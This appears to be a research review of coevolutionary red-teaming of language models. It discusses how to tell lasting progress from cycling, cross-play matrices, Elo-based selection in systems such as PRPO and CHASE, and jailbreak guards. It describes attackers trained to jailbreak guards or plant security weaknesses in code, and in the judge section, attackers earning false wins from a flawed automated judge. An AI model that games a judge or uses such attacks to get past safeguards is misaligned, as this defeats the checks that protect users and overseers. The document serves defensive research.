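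One comparison of substitution with automatic adjustment of λ used the numbers game, with 50 combinations of mutation bias and 50 runs of each. Substitution kept the two sides engaged for all 1,000 generations in every run for 38 of the combinations, compared with 12 for automatic adjustment. Part of this difference may come from the settings of automatic adjustment, the older method, which its designers had calibrated for shorter runs and a narrower range of biases. Better engagement didn't produce better players, since the unfavored side reached a perfect score in at least 40 of the 50 runs for 20 combinations with substitution and 21 with automatic adjustment.

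These methods are better at preventing a split between populations than at repairing one. When Cartlidge turned on reduced virulence after the populations had separated, they took as long to re-engage as they did without it. Substitution changes nothing once one side wins every match, because it then swaps the whole population with itself. A red-teaming run would need to apply either method early, and these experiments don't show that either works between language models. Both methods also demote the attackers that beat every defender, which are the run's most valuable findings, so a tester should save those attackers before selection removes them.

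### Stalls at 50%

A contest can also stall while each side wins half its matches. Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack described such "mediocre stable states" in 1998. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites their work for the difficulty of avoiding both the collapse of one side and an equilibrium in which both sides stop innovating.

Cartlidge illustrates the equilibrium with one population that tosses coins and another that predicts the results. Ideally, each predictor would guess heads and tails equally often. But if half the predictors always guess heads and the other half always guess tails, each is also right half the time against fair coins. Both sets of predictors therefore have the same fitness, although a coin that always lands heads would defeat every predictor that always guesses tails.

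Something similar could happen to guards that can run only one of two checks per message. A population in which half the guards always run the first check and half always run the second may have the same win rate as one in which every guard picks a check at random for each message. But in the first population, an attacker who learns which check a particular guard runs can get past it every time.

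Ficici and Pollack tried to keep an arms race going with three populations instead of two. One sets tests, and the other two, one "friendly" and one "hostile", try to pass them. A test gains fitness by being easy for the friendly population and hard for the hostile one, so a test that defeats everybody is no longer a success. In red-teaming, an attacker would have to beat one group of guards and lose to another. Cartlidge objects that the design is complicated and assumes a single test can play both roles.

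### When cycles help

Intransitivity can also help by keeping a population varied and stopping it from settling too early on one strategy, as Shi, Xie and Li (2025) point out in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*. Cartlidge describes a natural example, the side-blotched lizard, whose males come in three types with different mating strategies. Each type can spread when rare and declines when common, and field researchers saw the proportions of the three types oscillate over six years.

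In the three-by-three example, selection favors each attacker in turn, so testers who save every player collect all three. The run has to keep several players at once, or at least store copies, because with one player per side each new attacker replaces the last. If one attacker did best against every defender, selection would tend to discard the others, and the run might end with a single kind of attack.

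Even in a varied population, cycles make selection less reliable. Shi and colleagues note that a strong player can look weak if its matches fall at a bad moment in the cycle. If an algorithm scored attacker A while Z was the only defender, A would do very badly, and the algorithm might delete it just before X came back.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

The amount of cycling may depend on how skilled the players are. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the strategies of many games form the shape of a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everyone, and narrow at the tip because style matters less among the strongest players. It is widest in the middle, where many styles are about equally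 good and counter one another.

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that many games contain extremely long cycles of strategies. Their proof uses early moves as a code, which works as long as either player can still win. Each player signals which strategy they are using, decodes the opponent's signal, and then wins or loses according to a table fixed in advance. Go leaves room for at least 1,000 bits of this signaling, so it contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. These strategies often require a player to lose on purpose, and people are unlikely to use them. The proof therefore shows that long cycles exist, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary players run into them.

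For most of the nine games they studied, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players from search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose, and recorded the results of every pairing. All the games showed the spinning-top shape. *JiangJun* (2023) also found it in more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess). Rock-paper-scissors cycles were most common where average win rates were between 40% and 60%.

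Czarnecki and colleagues then simulated training. They started with a small pool of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest new player that beat the pool on average. Training went in circles when the pool was small, but it reached the best players in almost every experiment once the pool passed a critical size, which differed between games. Rock-paper-scissors shows why size matters. Paper can beat a pool that contains only rock without being any better overall, but a newcomer that beats every member of a pool containing rock, paper and scissors has to be stronger than all three.

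If red-teaming has the same shape, a run that starts with weak attackers and defenders needs a large pool of opponents to get through the wide middle, while one that starts with strong models can use a smaller pool. Early cycling would also be less worrying, since it should fade as both sides improve.

There are good reasons to doubt that red-teaming has this shape. The theory covers symmetric games, in which both players choose from the same strategies, while attackers and defenders have different jobs. It also concerns games that people play because they find them interesting, and some games from game theory don't fit it. One is Blotto, in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields. Its cycles get wider as skill rises, because stronger players have to mix more ways of dividing their forces. A defender that must spread limited effort over many kinds of attack is in much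 the same position, and in a contest like that, cycling would increase as the players improved.

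## How can a tester tell lasting progress from circling?

A tester can't tell lasting progress from circling by the win rate against current opponents, because that rate can stay near 50% whether the two sides improve together, go round in circles or change at random. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) calls graphs of such scores over time "effectively meaningless".

Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, distinguishes three kinds of progress, each defined by comparing new players with their ancestors against the same opponents. New players make local progress if they do better against current opponents, historical progress if they do better against the opponents from the run so far, and global progress if they do better against all possible opponents. Local progress is a gain in subjective fitness, and global progress is a gain in objective fitness.

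### Two runs with the same scores

Suppose a tester saves the best attacker and the best defender from each of four generations, then plays every saved attacker against every saved defender. The table of results is a cross-play matrix. The two examples below use invented numbers, and each entry is the attacker's chance of winning. In the first run, both sides improve steadily:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 |
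|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Attacker 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Attacker 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Attacker 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

In the second run, the sides cycle through the specialists from the earlier example. The attackers are A, B, C and then A again, and the defenders are Y, Z, X and then Y again:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 |
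|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Attacker 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Attacker 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Attacker 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the matches between players of the same generation. Every entry on it is 0.5 in both tables, so a tester who saw only those matches couldn't tell the runs apart.

Each column shows how successive attackers did against one fixed defender, and each row shows how successive defenders did against one fixed attacker. In the steady run, every column rises and every row falls, so each new player is better than the last against every opponent. In the cycle, the first column goes from 0.5 to 0.9, then to 0.1, then back to 0.5, and the fourth row matches the first.

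Comparing each attacker with the previous generation's defender (the matches just below the diagonal) would wrongly make the cycling run look better than the steady one. Attackers win 90% of these matches in the cycling run and 70% in the steady run.

Miconi and Channon's *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* uses such tables to study simulated creatures that competed for a cube. If a champion lost to an opponent that the previous champion had beaten, that was a sign of forgetting. Long stretches of nearly identical results suggested that evolution had settled on one type of creature.

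A full matrix with 20 saved versions on each side and 100 conversations per pairing takes 40,000 conversations. Miconi and Channon cut the number of pairings in a 500-generation matrix by a factor of 100 by using only every tenth champion. This preserves long trends but can hide short cycles. In the invented cycle, a tester who saved every third generation would get the same two players each time and conclude that nothing had changed.

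### From a frozen opponent to a new attacker

The simplest improvement on current scores is to freeze the first defender and play every new attacker against it. The results form the first column of the matrix. They distinguish the two runs over four generations, but after two generations the cycling run looks better, because its score has risen from 0.5 to 0.9 while the other run's has risen to 0.7. The test also stops being useful once attackers beat the frozen defender nearly every time.

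A harder test is to play each attacker against all earlier defenders. Attacker 4 wins 80% of its matches against defenders 1 to 3 in the steady run, and 50% in the cycle. *Tracking the Red Queen* (Cliff and Miller, 1995) introduced this test for simulated pursuers and evaders, and showed the results as a shaded grid called a CIAO plot, for "current individual versus ancestral opponent". Steady progress should produce a smooth change in shading, and regular cycling should produce diagonal bands.

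The full cross-play matrix adds opponents from later generations. However, Miconi's thesis, *The Road to Everywhere* (2007), argues that this isn't an independent test, because the player's lineage trained against half of the opponents and the other half descend from those. Judging a run by its own matrix is therefore like testing a classifier on its training data. A very large improvement is still some evidence of global progress, but a small one may not be.

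Nolfi and Floreano found that predator and prey robots trained against past champions beat their own ancestors more reliably. Miconi notes, however, that in some circumstances these robots lost to others trained without past champions.

Held-out opponents avoid this problem. They can come from separate runs, as in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), which evolved predator and prey robots ten times with each of four algorithms and tested each run's champions against those from other runs. Simione and Nolfi (2019) wrote that competitive coevolution had shown no long-term global progress and that cycling was the most common outcome. The 2025 paper reports such progress with all four algorithms, but its evidence comes mainly from cross-play matrices. It used the matches between separate runs to rank the algorithms.

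In red-teaming, held-out opponents can also be attack methods that the run never used. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) hardened a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on successful attacks from one existing method, then tested it against that method and four others. They scored its answers with StrongREJECT, which is 0 for a refusal and rises toward 1 as a harmful answer becomes more convincing and specific. The average score fell by 79% against the method used in training but by only 9% against the other four, so a tester who used only the familiar method would have greatly overestimated the defender's progress. When the model was hardened on attacks from CHASE's own trained attacker instead, the score against those same four methods fell by 51%.

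Even a varied set of held-out opponents may not include one that exploits a particular defender's weakness. In the 2025 robot experiments, one champion predator produced by the strongest algorithm was generally effective, but one prey could make it spin harmlessly on the spot.

The most demanding test is to freeze the final defender and train a new attacker against it. For comparison, the tester also trains an attacker against the first defender, with the same starting model and budget. If the attacker succeeds 60% of the time against the first defender and 25% against the last, the defender has become harder to attack, at least for that kind of attacker and that amount of training. If both figures are 60%, gains against older attacks have not made the defender harder for a new attacker to beat. The same tests work for attackers with the roles reversed.

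### Separating skill from cycles

A large matrix is hard to judge by eye, but a tester can split it into a perfectly transitive part, which a single skill rating per player explains, and a perfectly cyclic part, which ratings don't explain. *The Network HHD* (2020) proves that every tournament has exactly one such split. The size of the cyclic part is the tournament's distance from the nearest perfectly transitive one. Hamilton and colleagues use the same split, known as the Hodge decomposition, to study Elo ratings.

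For a complete table of attackers and defenders, averages give a simple version:

Skill part = attacker's average + defender's average − overall average

All three averages are attackers' win rates. In the steady run, attacker 4 averages 0.725 across all defenders, the attackers average 0.725 against defender 1, and the overall average is 0.5. The skill part for this pairing is therefore 0.725 + 0.725 − 0.5 = 0.95, close to the actual 0.9. Over the whole table, the skill part explains about 98% of the variation in results. In the first three generations of the cycle, every average is 0.5, so the skill part explains none of the variation.

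A large skill part doesn't prove progress, because the calculation ignores the order of the generations. A run whose players all got steadily worse could also score 98%. The tester therefore has to check that skill rises over time, as it does in the steady run, where the attackers' averages go from 0.275 to 0.425, 0.575 and 0.725. A large cyclic part shows that the saved players include specialists, but not that the run kept returning to them.

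The leftover 2% in the steady run isn't a cycle either, since the players rank in the same order against every opponent. It appears because skill numbers don't add up exactly to the results. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) deals with this problem in single-population games by giving each player two numbers instead of one and breaking the results into simpler games, each fully transitive or fully cyclic. If the largest of these is transitive, the original game is mainly transitive, even if no set of Elo ratings fits it.

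### Chance and drift that look like cycles

Random results can look cyclic. If three players each play the others once and every match is a coin toss, the results form a rock-paper-scissors cycle a quarter of the time. This helps explain why chance added cycles to Richter's simulated tournaments.

Sampling noise also affects cross-play matrices. If an attacker's true chance of winning is 50%, the matrix entry will usually fall between 0.3 and 0.7 after 20 conversations, and between 0.4 and 0.6 after 100. When every true chance in the table is 50%, noise alone puts an average of 60% of the variation into the "cyclic" part of a four-by-four table, and 82% in a ten-by-ten table.

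A tester can check for this by simulating many tables from the skill part alone, with the same number of conversations per pairing. A real cycle should produce a larger cyclic part than nearly all the simulated tables do. It should also reappear in the same pairings when the tester reruns the matches.

Populations can also drift, meaning they change at random without selection. Cartlidge and Bullock compared drift with cycling in rock-paper-scissors. When each player was a set of three probabilities, the populations cycled about every 40 generations and the CIAO plot showed clear diagonal bands. When the players were small programs that could react to an opponent's moves, the cycles became irregular and the plot showed a tartan pattern of uneven blocks. Cartlidge and Bullock then turned selection off by choosing parents at random, and the plot showed a similar tartan pattern. Of 22 plots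 they found in the literature, ten were tartan, eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and none had regular bands.

Researchers could tell irregular cycling from drift in rock-paper-scissors by recording which moves the best players favored. Under selection, a shift to rock on one side usually led to a shift to paper on the other, while under drift the two sides changed independently. Red-teamers could similarly record the main category of attack and the main safeguard in each generation, then check whether changes on one side regularly follow changes on the other.

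### Wins that come from the judge

All of these tests depend on the judge. Suppose it credits an attacker with 30 wins in 100 conversations early in a run and 45 in 100 later, but human reviewers confirm only 27 and 26. The attacker has become better at getting wins from the judge without beating the defender more often. Testing against held-out defenders may not reveal this if the same judge scores those conversations.

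Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, looked for attacks wrongly scored as successes while training an attacker against the safety filters of a financial-services system. Some attacks counted only if they contained a specified piece of private information. An older automatic check wrongly accepted 13.5% of the attacks that lacked it, while the best alternative wrongly accepted 2.5%.

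The judge also credited attacks that caused a different failure from the intended one. Liu and colleagues picked out 274 wins where the judge's explanation suggested this mistake. One author reviewed them and found that none had achieved its objective. A second model rejected 223 of them, or 81%. These figures don't show how common false wins are, because the researchers selected suspicious cases. The study also did not test whether the attacker had learned to exploit the judge's mistake.

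A second judge that agrees closely with the original may share its mistakes, so high agreement alone doesn't make it useful. The model that caught most of the false wins agreed with the original judge on only 80% of ordinary cases. Another model, trained on the original judge's decisions, reached 92%, but it may have learned the judge's mistakes too, and the researchers didn't report how it did on the 274 false wins.

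### Three rounds of CHASE

The full CHASE experiment shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In each round, the attacker trains against the latest defender, and its successful attacks become training material for the next one. Markasserithodi and colleagues ran three rounds and tested each new defender with the same five held-out methods:

| Round | Attack success rate | Convincingness of harmful answers (1 to 5) | Mean StrongREJECT score on held-out attacks |
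|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.479 |
| 1 | 51% | 4.79 | 0.272 |
| 2 | 62% | 2.83 | 0.162 |
| 3 | 76% | 2.38 | 0.115 |

The attacker pulled ahead on attack success rate, which counts every answer that isn't a refusal, but the answers became much less convincing. On StrongREJECT, which takes answer quality into account, the attacker's own average fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22. These scores also come from attackers facing different defenders, as on the diagonal of an attacker-by-defender matrix.

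The held-out scores are better evidence because the attack methods stayed the same. They suggest that the defender did improve on average, though results varied by method. An adaptive method still scored about 0.25 against the third defender. On one of the two sets of harmful requests, another method scored higher against the third defender (0.104) than against the original model (0.040). Markasserithodi and colleagues do not report training an attacker against the third defender.

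The defender from the first round refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44% of 250 safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones. Defenders from later rounds were not tested on harmless requests, so some of their improvement could have come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

### The smallest useful set of measurements

A claim that a defender made lasting progress during a run needs at least five measurements:

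1. A cross-play matrix of about five saved attackers and five saved defenders, with at least 100 conversations per pairing. This takes 2,500 conversations and can reveal forgetting and longer cycles. The developers of two red-teaming systems, PRPO and FORK, have published cross-play results.
2. The success of the same held-out attacks against the first and last defenders, reported separately for each method.
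3. The success of new attackers trained with equal budgets against the first and last defenders.
4. A human review of randomly chosen wins and losses from early and late in the run, to estimate how often the judge is wrong and whether its errors are increasing.
5. The refusal rates of the first and last defenders on the same harmless requests, including some that resemble harmful ones, to check that the defender isn't simply refusing more of everything.

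## How well does Elo-based selection work in a complete red-teaming system?

Peer-Relative Policy Optimization (PRPO) is the fullest test so far of rating-based selection in red-teaming. It produced better defenders than training one attacker against one defender. In code review, switching off selection removed about a third of that advantage, but PRPO's developers ran no experiment that isolates the effect of the Elo ratings.

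### The contest

Pahwa and colleagues built PRPO mainly for code review. The attacker receives a programming task in a real web application and a working solution, which it must alter to introduce a given type of security weakness. In about 30% of tasks, it must make a harmless change instead. The defender reads the altered code, reports whether the code is safe, and states its confidence.

The judge is a program that runs the code. An attack counts only if the application still builds, passes its tests and does its task, and a prepared exploit then works against it. This is stricter than having a tool inspect the code without running it. In a sample of 600 alterations, such a tool flagged 18.3% of those that no exploit could trigger, so an attacker rewarded by the tool could have scored points for them. Running the code can also miss weaknesses, because each exploit tests for only one type.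 When the researchers reviewed 60 alterations that the judge had certified as clean, they found two that arguably weakened security.

Each side has four LoRA adapters, and all eight share one frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. The adapters start as identical copies and grow apart as training reinforces chance differences in what they write. A run lasts 1,000 rounds, and a round goes as follows:

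1. Two attackers each write an alteration for the same task.
2. All four defenders, frozen for this step, review both alterations. An attacker earns nothing if its code fails the judge's checks. Otherwise it earns 1 minus the defenders' average confidence in the correct answer.
3. Two defenders review one of the saved alterations and earn more for a confident correct verdict, with a penalty for false alarms.
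4. Training compares each adapter's reward with that of the peer that faced the same task.
5. The system updates the Elo ratings.

The peer comparison in step 4 is PRPO's main novelty. Suppose the two attackers earn 0.32 and 0.68. PRPO credits them with −0.36 and +0.36, so training discourages what the weaker one did. The ordinary method subtracts a baseline averaged over many tasks. If that average were 0.25, both attackers would get positive credit, mostly because this task happened to be easy for attackers.

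### What the ratings decide

Every adapter starts with a rating of 1200, and K is 32. The ratings determine which adapters face a task together, since the second must normally be within 120 points of the first. A 120-point gap corresponds to a predicted score of about 0.67 for the higher-rated adapter, so no pairing should be more lopsided than about two to one. At the end, the ratings also determine which of the four defenders to deploy.

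They do not directly determine which adapter to replace. Every 50 rounds, PRPO removes the adapter with the lowest fitness on each side:

Fitness = mean match outcome + 0.3 × mean distance from the most similar peer

The distance counts differences on six features of an attack. Pahwa and colleagues call the first term the "mean Elo outcome", but their algorithm averages match results rather than ratings, so the term is closer to a win rate. A child of the surviving adapters fills the empty place, and fitter survivors are more likely to be parents. This happens 20 times on each side during a run.

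The diversity term can keep a weaker adapter in the population. If the distance runs from 0 to 1, an adapter with a mean outcome of 0.45 and a distance of 0.5 has a fitness of 0.60. It is kept over one with a mean outcome of 0.55 and a distance of 0.1, whose fitness is 0.58.

The mean outcome is also noisy, because each adapter plays in only about 25 rounds between replacements. If each round counts as a win or a loss, then in about a quarter of comparisons an adapter with a true win rate of 55% will look worse than one with a true win rate of 45%.

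Matchmaking may bias selection. In Pahwa and colleagues' worked example, the attacker with the lower reward loses Elo points, which suggests that a match outcome means doing better than the peer on the same task. If so, an adapter's mean outcome depends on which peers it meets, and the 120-point window restricts them. If four adapters were rated 1300, 1290, 1110 and 1100, the top two would meet only each other, and so would the bottom two. All four would have mean outcomes close to 0.5, so the adapter rated 1290 would look no fitter than the one rated 1100. PRPO never replaces its elite adapters, which may prevent the worst of these mistakes. But it still selects on a score that, unlike an Elo rating, doesn't adjust for the uneven schedule its matchmaking creates.

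### Results in code review

Pahwa and colleagues trained on one application and then, without further training, tested the deployed defender on that application and four others written in different programming languages. Balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing, is the average of the share of unsafe alterations that the defender flags and the share of safe ones that it passes.

| Training method | Training application | Unseen applications |
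|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| Population trained against a frozen attacker | – | 60.8% |
| Single attacker and defender | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Four independent pairs, defenders vote | 83.2% | 62.2% |
| Population with an ordinary baseline | 85.4% | 62.5% |
| PRPO | 87.0% | 64.8% |

PRPO's lead of 3.4 points over the single pair is much larger than chance would explain, since the standard error of such differences was about half a point. Most of the lead comes from the peer comparison. The population with PRPO's ratings and replacement rule but an ordinary baseline was only 1.1 points better than the single pair. It was only 0.3 points better than four pairs that never interacted, although the separate pairs need four defenders at test time and the population needs one.

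Sending two adapters to each task and comparing them seems to help largely because each adapter then sees more tasks for the same number of attempts. In another control, Pahwa and colleagues kept the population and its replacement rule but had one adapter attempt each task twice and compared its two attempts. Each adapter saw 250 different tasks, and the system scored 62.4%. When they doubled the number of attempts, each adapter saw 500 tasks, as in PRPO, and the score rose to 64.4%, nearly level with PRPO. The extra attempts could also have helped by themselves.

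An adapting opponent and a population work better together than either does alone. A population with a frozen attacker gained 1.5 points over supervised training, a single pair with an adapting attacker gained 2.1, and PRPO, which combines a population with an adapting attacker, gained 5.5.

The defender's absolute performance is modest. A simple classifier that used only surface features of the alterations, such as their size and how many conditions they added or removed, scored 57.9% on the unseen applications. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 10% of safe code, PRPO's defender caught 53% of the unsafe alterations in those applications, compared with 42% after supervised training alone.

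A second experiment used a 9-billion-parameter model that searches a whole code repository for a reported weakness. Out of 172 known vulnerabilities, the untrained model found 7, the single pair's defender 14, the population with an ordinary baseline 16, and PRPO 18. After training on six more applications, PRPO found 23. The methods ranked in the same order as in the main experiment, but a difference of two vulnerabilities is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

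### Results against jailbreaks

The same algorithm can train guards against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to answer a harmful request. The attackers rewrite harmful requests, and the defenders screen prompts before they reach a frozen target model. The test used 1,725 existing prompts that PRPO's attackers had not written and a different judge from the one used in training.

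| Guard | Attack success rate | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| WildGuard, an existing guard | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| Supervised training only | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Single attacker and defender | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Four independent pairs | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| Population with an ordinary baseline | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| PRPO | 4.6% | 3.8% |

About half the test prompts are harmless, which lowers every success rate. On the harmful prompts alone, PRPO cut the rate from 72.0% to 9.2%. A third model, used as a second judge, ranked the guards in the same order. The refusal column, which uses a separate set of 250 safe prompts, shows that PRPO did not achieve this by blocking more prompts of every kind.

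In this experiment, the population mattered more than the peer comparison. Moving from a single pair to a population with an ordinary baseline lowered the rate by 2.3 points, and adding the peer comparison lowered it by another 1.3 (p = 0.041 over 12 runs). However, four independent pairs with no contest between peers and no replacement already lowered it by 1.8 points. Pahwa and colleagues did not test a jailbreak population without replacement, so it is unknown how much selection contributes to the jailbreak results.

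### What replacement and diversity add

The one direct test of selection was in code review. Pahwa and colleagues turned off replacement and the diversity term together, so the same four adapters on each side trained to the end, but they kept the peer comparison.

| Measure | PRPO | Without replacement and diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy on unseen applications | 64.8% | 63.6% |
| Collapsed runs | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
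| Strategy coverage, out of six features | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Correlation between peers' rewards | 0.60 | 0.86 |

The 1.2-point fall in accuracy is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02 over 12 runs) and is the best evidence in red-teaming that this kind of selection helps. It is about a third of PRPO's lead over the single pair.

The other rows suggest that this happened because the adapters drifted toward the same behavior without replacement, and peers that behave alike learn little from being compared. A run counted as collapsed if, for example, the defender accepted or rejected nearly everything over the last 100 rounds, or the attackers settled on a single strategy. The number of collapsed runs rose from one to five, but with 12 runs in each group, a gap at least that wide would appear about 15% of the time if the true rates were equal. The fall in coverage is less surprising because the fitness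 formula rewards attackers for differing on those same six features.

The way PRPO makes new adapters hardly affects accuracy. When Pahwa and colleagues filled empty places with exact copies of good survivors, instead of mutated or combined ones, accuracy was 64.5%, a difference from the usual method that is within the noise.

### Progress or circling?

Against the current defenders, the attackers' evasion rate (the share of attacks that get past the defender) averaged about 0.14, and its trend line fell by only 0.005 over 1,000 rounds. Pahwa and colleagues take this steadiness as a sign that both sides were adapting. By itself it is weak evidence, because the rate can be just as steady when a run has stalled or is going in circles.

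Matches against frozen opponents are more informative. The attackers' evasion rate against the first defender rose from 0.19 to 0.37, and the defenders' balanced accuracy against the first attacker rose from 62% to 89%, so neither side had stalled.

The cross-play matrix also looks like steady progress. With 120 attacks per pairing, late attackers evaded early defenders 38% of the time, early attackers evaded late defenders 5% of the time, and attackers evaded defenders from the same stage 14% of the time. Skill ratings explain much of this variation, but what remained was six times what sampling noise would produce. This could mean that some attackers were specialists against particular defenders. It could also be an artifact, because evasion rates near zero can barely fall further, so skill effects stop being additive. Pahwa and colleagues therefore did not test the remaining variation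 for significance.

Pahwa and colleagues also rejected a popular way of looking for cycles, which is to count "incomparable" pairs. Two defenders are incomparable if each does better than the other against at least one attacker. A perfectly steady run would have no such pairs. However, if two equally good defenders face six attackers, one will do better against all six by luck only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶), so about 97% of such pairs will look incomparable without any cycle. They calculated that chance would make about 14 of the 15 pairs in their own matrix incomparable, so a high count isn't evidence of cycling. This objection is strongest for defenders of similar strength. The first and last defenders differed by about 0.31 in average evasion rate, so sampling noise of 0.04 to 0.09 per entry should rarely change which of them does better against a given attacker.

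The defenders showed little forgetting. The final code reviewer caught 94.2% of the attacks that had fooled earlier versions. In the jailbreak experiment, attackers from a quarter of the way and halfway through training succeeded against the final guard 5.1% and 6.4% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the final attackers. But PRPO can draw the frozen opponents from an archive as well as from the current population, so replacement may not be the reason for the low forgetting.

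The final jailbreak attackers also did better against WildGuard, which was not used in training. Their success rate rose from 12.4% at the start to 27.8%. A guard trained by PRPO against a frozen attacker let through 18.6% of the final attackers' prompts, compared with 9.3% for the final guard, whose opponents had kept adapting. These results suggest that both the attackers and the guard improved. However, the final guard had trained against these attackers and WildGuard had not, so the gap between 9.3% and 27.8% overstates how much better the final guard would be against an unfamiliar attacker.

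In code review, Pahwa and colleagues tested the final defender against an attacker from a separate run, and the defender's balanced accuracy was 62.3%. They did not test defenders trained with the other methods on the same attacks, so this figure has no baseline. They also did not train a new attacker against the finished defender, which would have been the hardest test.

In an earlier experiment from the same project, swings in the evasion rate could have been due to chance, though they resembled an arms race. The attacker and defender had frozen weights and adapted only by rewriting notes in their prompts. Over 36 rounds, the evasion rate was 33% in the first third, 71% in the second and 29% in the last, as if the attacker had found a trick and the defender had then learned to stop it. But each third contained only six or seven real attacks, and in simulations, an attacker that never changed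 produced swings at least that large 28% of the time. Pahwa and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from the pattern.

### The comparisons nobody ran

PRPO's results are better evidence for the combination of ratings, replacement and diversity than for any one of them. Pahwa and colleagues removed replacement and the diversity term together, so the 1.2-point difference could come from either. The diversity term only influences which adapter gets replaced, so it can't be tested without replacement. They could easily have tested replacement without the diversity term by setting the 0.3 in the fitness formula to zero, but the published variants don't include this.

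Pahwa and colleagues also did not include a version that replaces an adapter at random. Some of the benefit might come simply from restarting one adapter from another every 50 rounds, regardless of which one is replaced. With about 25 noisy results per decision, the real rule may already be partly random. They did not vary the 50-round interval either. A shorter interval would make each decision noisier, and a longer one would leave weak adapters in place for longer.

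Most important for judging Elo, no variant replaces the adapter with the lowest rating. Nor does any variant drop ratings, match peers at random, and pick the deployed defender by validation accuracy. Ratings could have mattered most in choosing the deployed defender, but Pahwa and colleagues report no accuracy for the three defenders that were not chosen. The chosen defender may have been the best of the four, or all four may have been about equally good.

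Some indirect evidence comes from simulations in *RoboPhD*, where agents compete at the same task instead of attacking each other. A fixed budget of 600 evaluations can be spent on a few thorough rounds or many shallow ones. With shallow rounds, Elo ranked the best agent first 43.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a random choice. Elo had an advantage over single elimination because it carried information from one round to the next. A running win rate would do this too, so the simulation supports keeping old results more than it supports Elo in particular. PRPO's replacement rule makes little use of old results, since it scores each adapter on the results since the last replacement.

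### TrueSkill as a fitness score

TrueSkill is a better fit for players that are still learning. By default a new player starts with a skill estimate of 25 and an uncertainty of about 8.3. Results move the estimate and usually shrink the uncertainty. Before each update, the system adds back a little uncertainty in case the player has changed, so older results gradually count for less.

*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) gives a good reason to use such a rating as a fitness score. The method evolves a model's system prompts while reinforcement learning changes its weights. A prompt that scored 60% last week on easy problems may be worse than one that scores 50% today on hard ones, and the model has also changed in between. Scores from the same step are comparable because all the prompts are tested on the same problems with the same weights. The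 method therefore keeps only the ranking from each step and uses TrueSkill to combine the rankings over time. Scores in a red-teaming run are similarly hard to compare whenever the opponents change.

PopuLoRA, the system in which teachers write programming problems for students, comes closer than PRPO to selecting on a rating. Creus Castanyer and colleagues pair each teacher with a student of similar rating and record a win for whichever side did better than expected. At each replacement, they remove the players with the lowest cautious estimate:

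Cautious estimate = estimated skill − k × uncertainty

With k = 1, a player with an estimate of 27 and an uncertainty of 4 scores 23, and a player with an estimate of 25 and an uncertainty of 1 scores 24. The rule removes the first player, even though it is probably the better one. This protects a run from players whose high ratings come from a few lucky matches, but it also penalizes players that have played fewer matches. In red-teaming, it could remove a promising new attacker before anyone had measured it properly, so the starting rating of new players matters a lot.

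In PopuLoRA, the lead alternated between teachers and students throughout training. For a while the teachers' problems were too hard for the students, then the students caught up, and then the teachers pulled ahead again. Creus Castanyer and colleagues interpret this as an arms race. Cycling would also produce an alternating lead, but there is some evidence against pure cycling. The teachers' programs became longer and more deeply nested, and they kept spreading into new regions of a map of 4,096 program types. When a single model both wrote and solved the problems, its programs became simpler and its coverage of the map soon stopped growing. PopuLoRA did not test late students on early teachers' problems, which would have been a more direct check for forgetting.

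The population's final scores are little evidence that selection helped. Averaged over ten coding and mathematics benchmarks, the single model scored 42.3%, the four students in the main population averaged 45.5%, and a lone student trained with a lone teacher scored 45.4%. The population did better than the pair at coding (58.9% against 57.1%) and slightly worse at mathematics (39.8% against 40.4%). Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the teacher and student roles was the main cause of the improvement. They gave each adapter the same amount of training, so the population of eight used four times as many model outputs as the pair. PRPO's comparison was stricter in this respect, because it gave the single pair and the population the same total number of attacks.

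A population of eight teachers and eight students averaged about 42.5%, but it had half as much training, so this result doesn't show that larger populations are worse. Neither Pahwa and colleagues nor Creus Castanyer and colleagues report a run of a full population without ratings. Pahwa and colleagues did try keeping the population but switching off replacement, while Creus Castanyer and colleagues report no such run.

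## Do attackers and defenders overfit to the opponents they meet?

Attackers and defenders often become specialists, but few red-teaming experiments have measured directly whether they overfit. The quantity to measure is a gap:

Overfitting gap = performance against the training pool − performance against comparable held-out opponents

Suppose an attacker wins 80% of its matches against the ten guards it trained on and 50% against ten guards it has never met. Some or all of that 30-point gap may exist because the new guards are harder to beat. Testing a second attacker that trained on neither group gives an estimate of the difference in difficulty. If it wins 40% against the first ten and 30% against the new ten, about 10 points of the gap come from difficulty and about 20 from overfitting.

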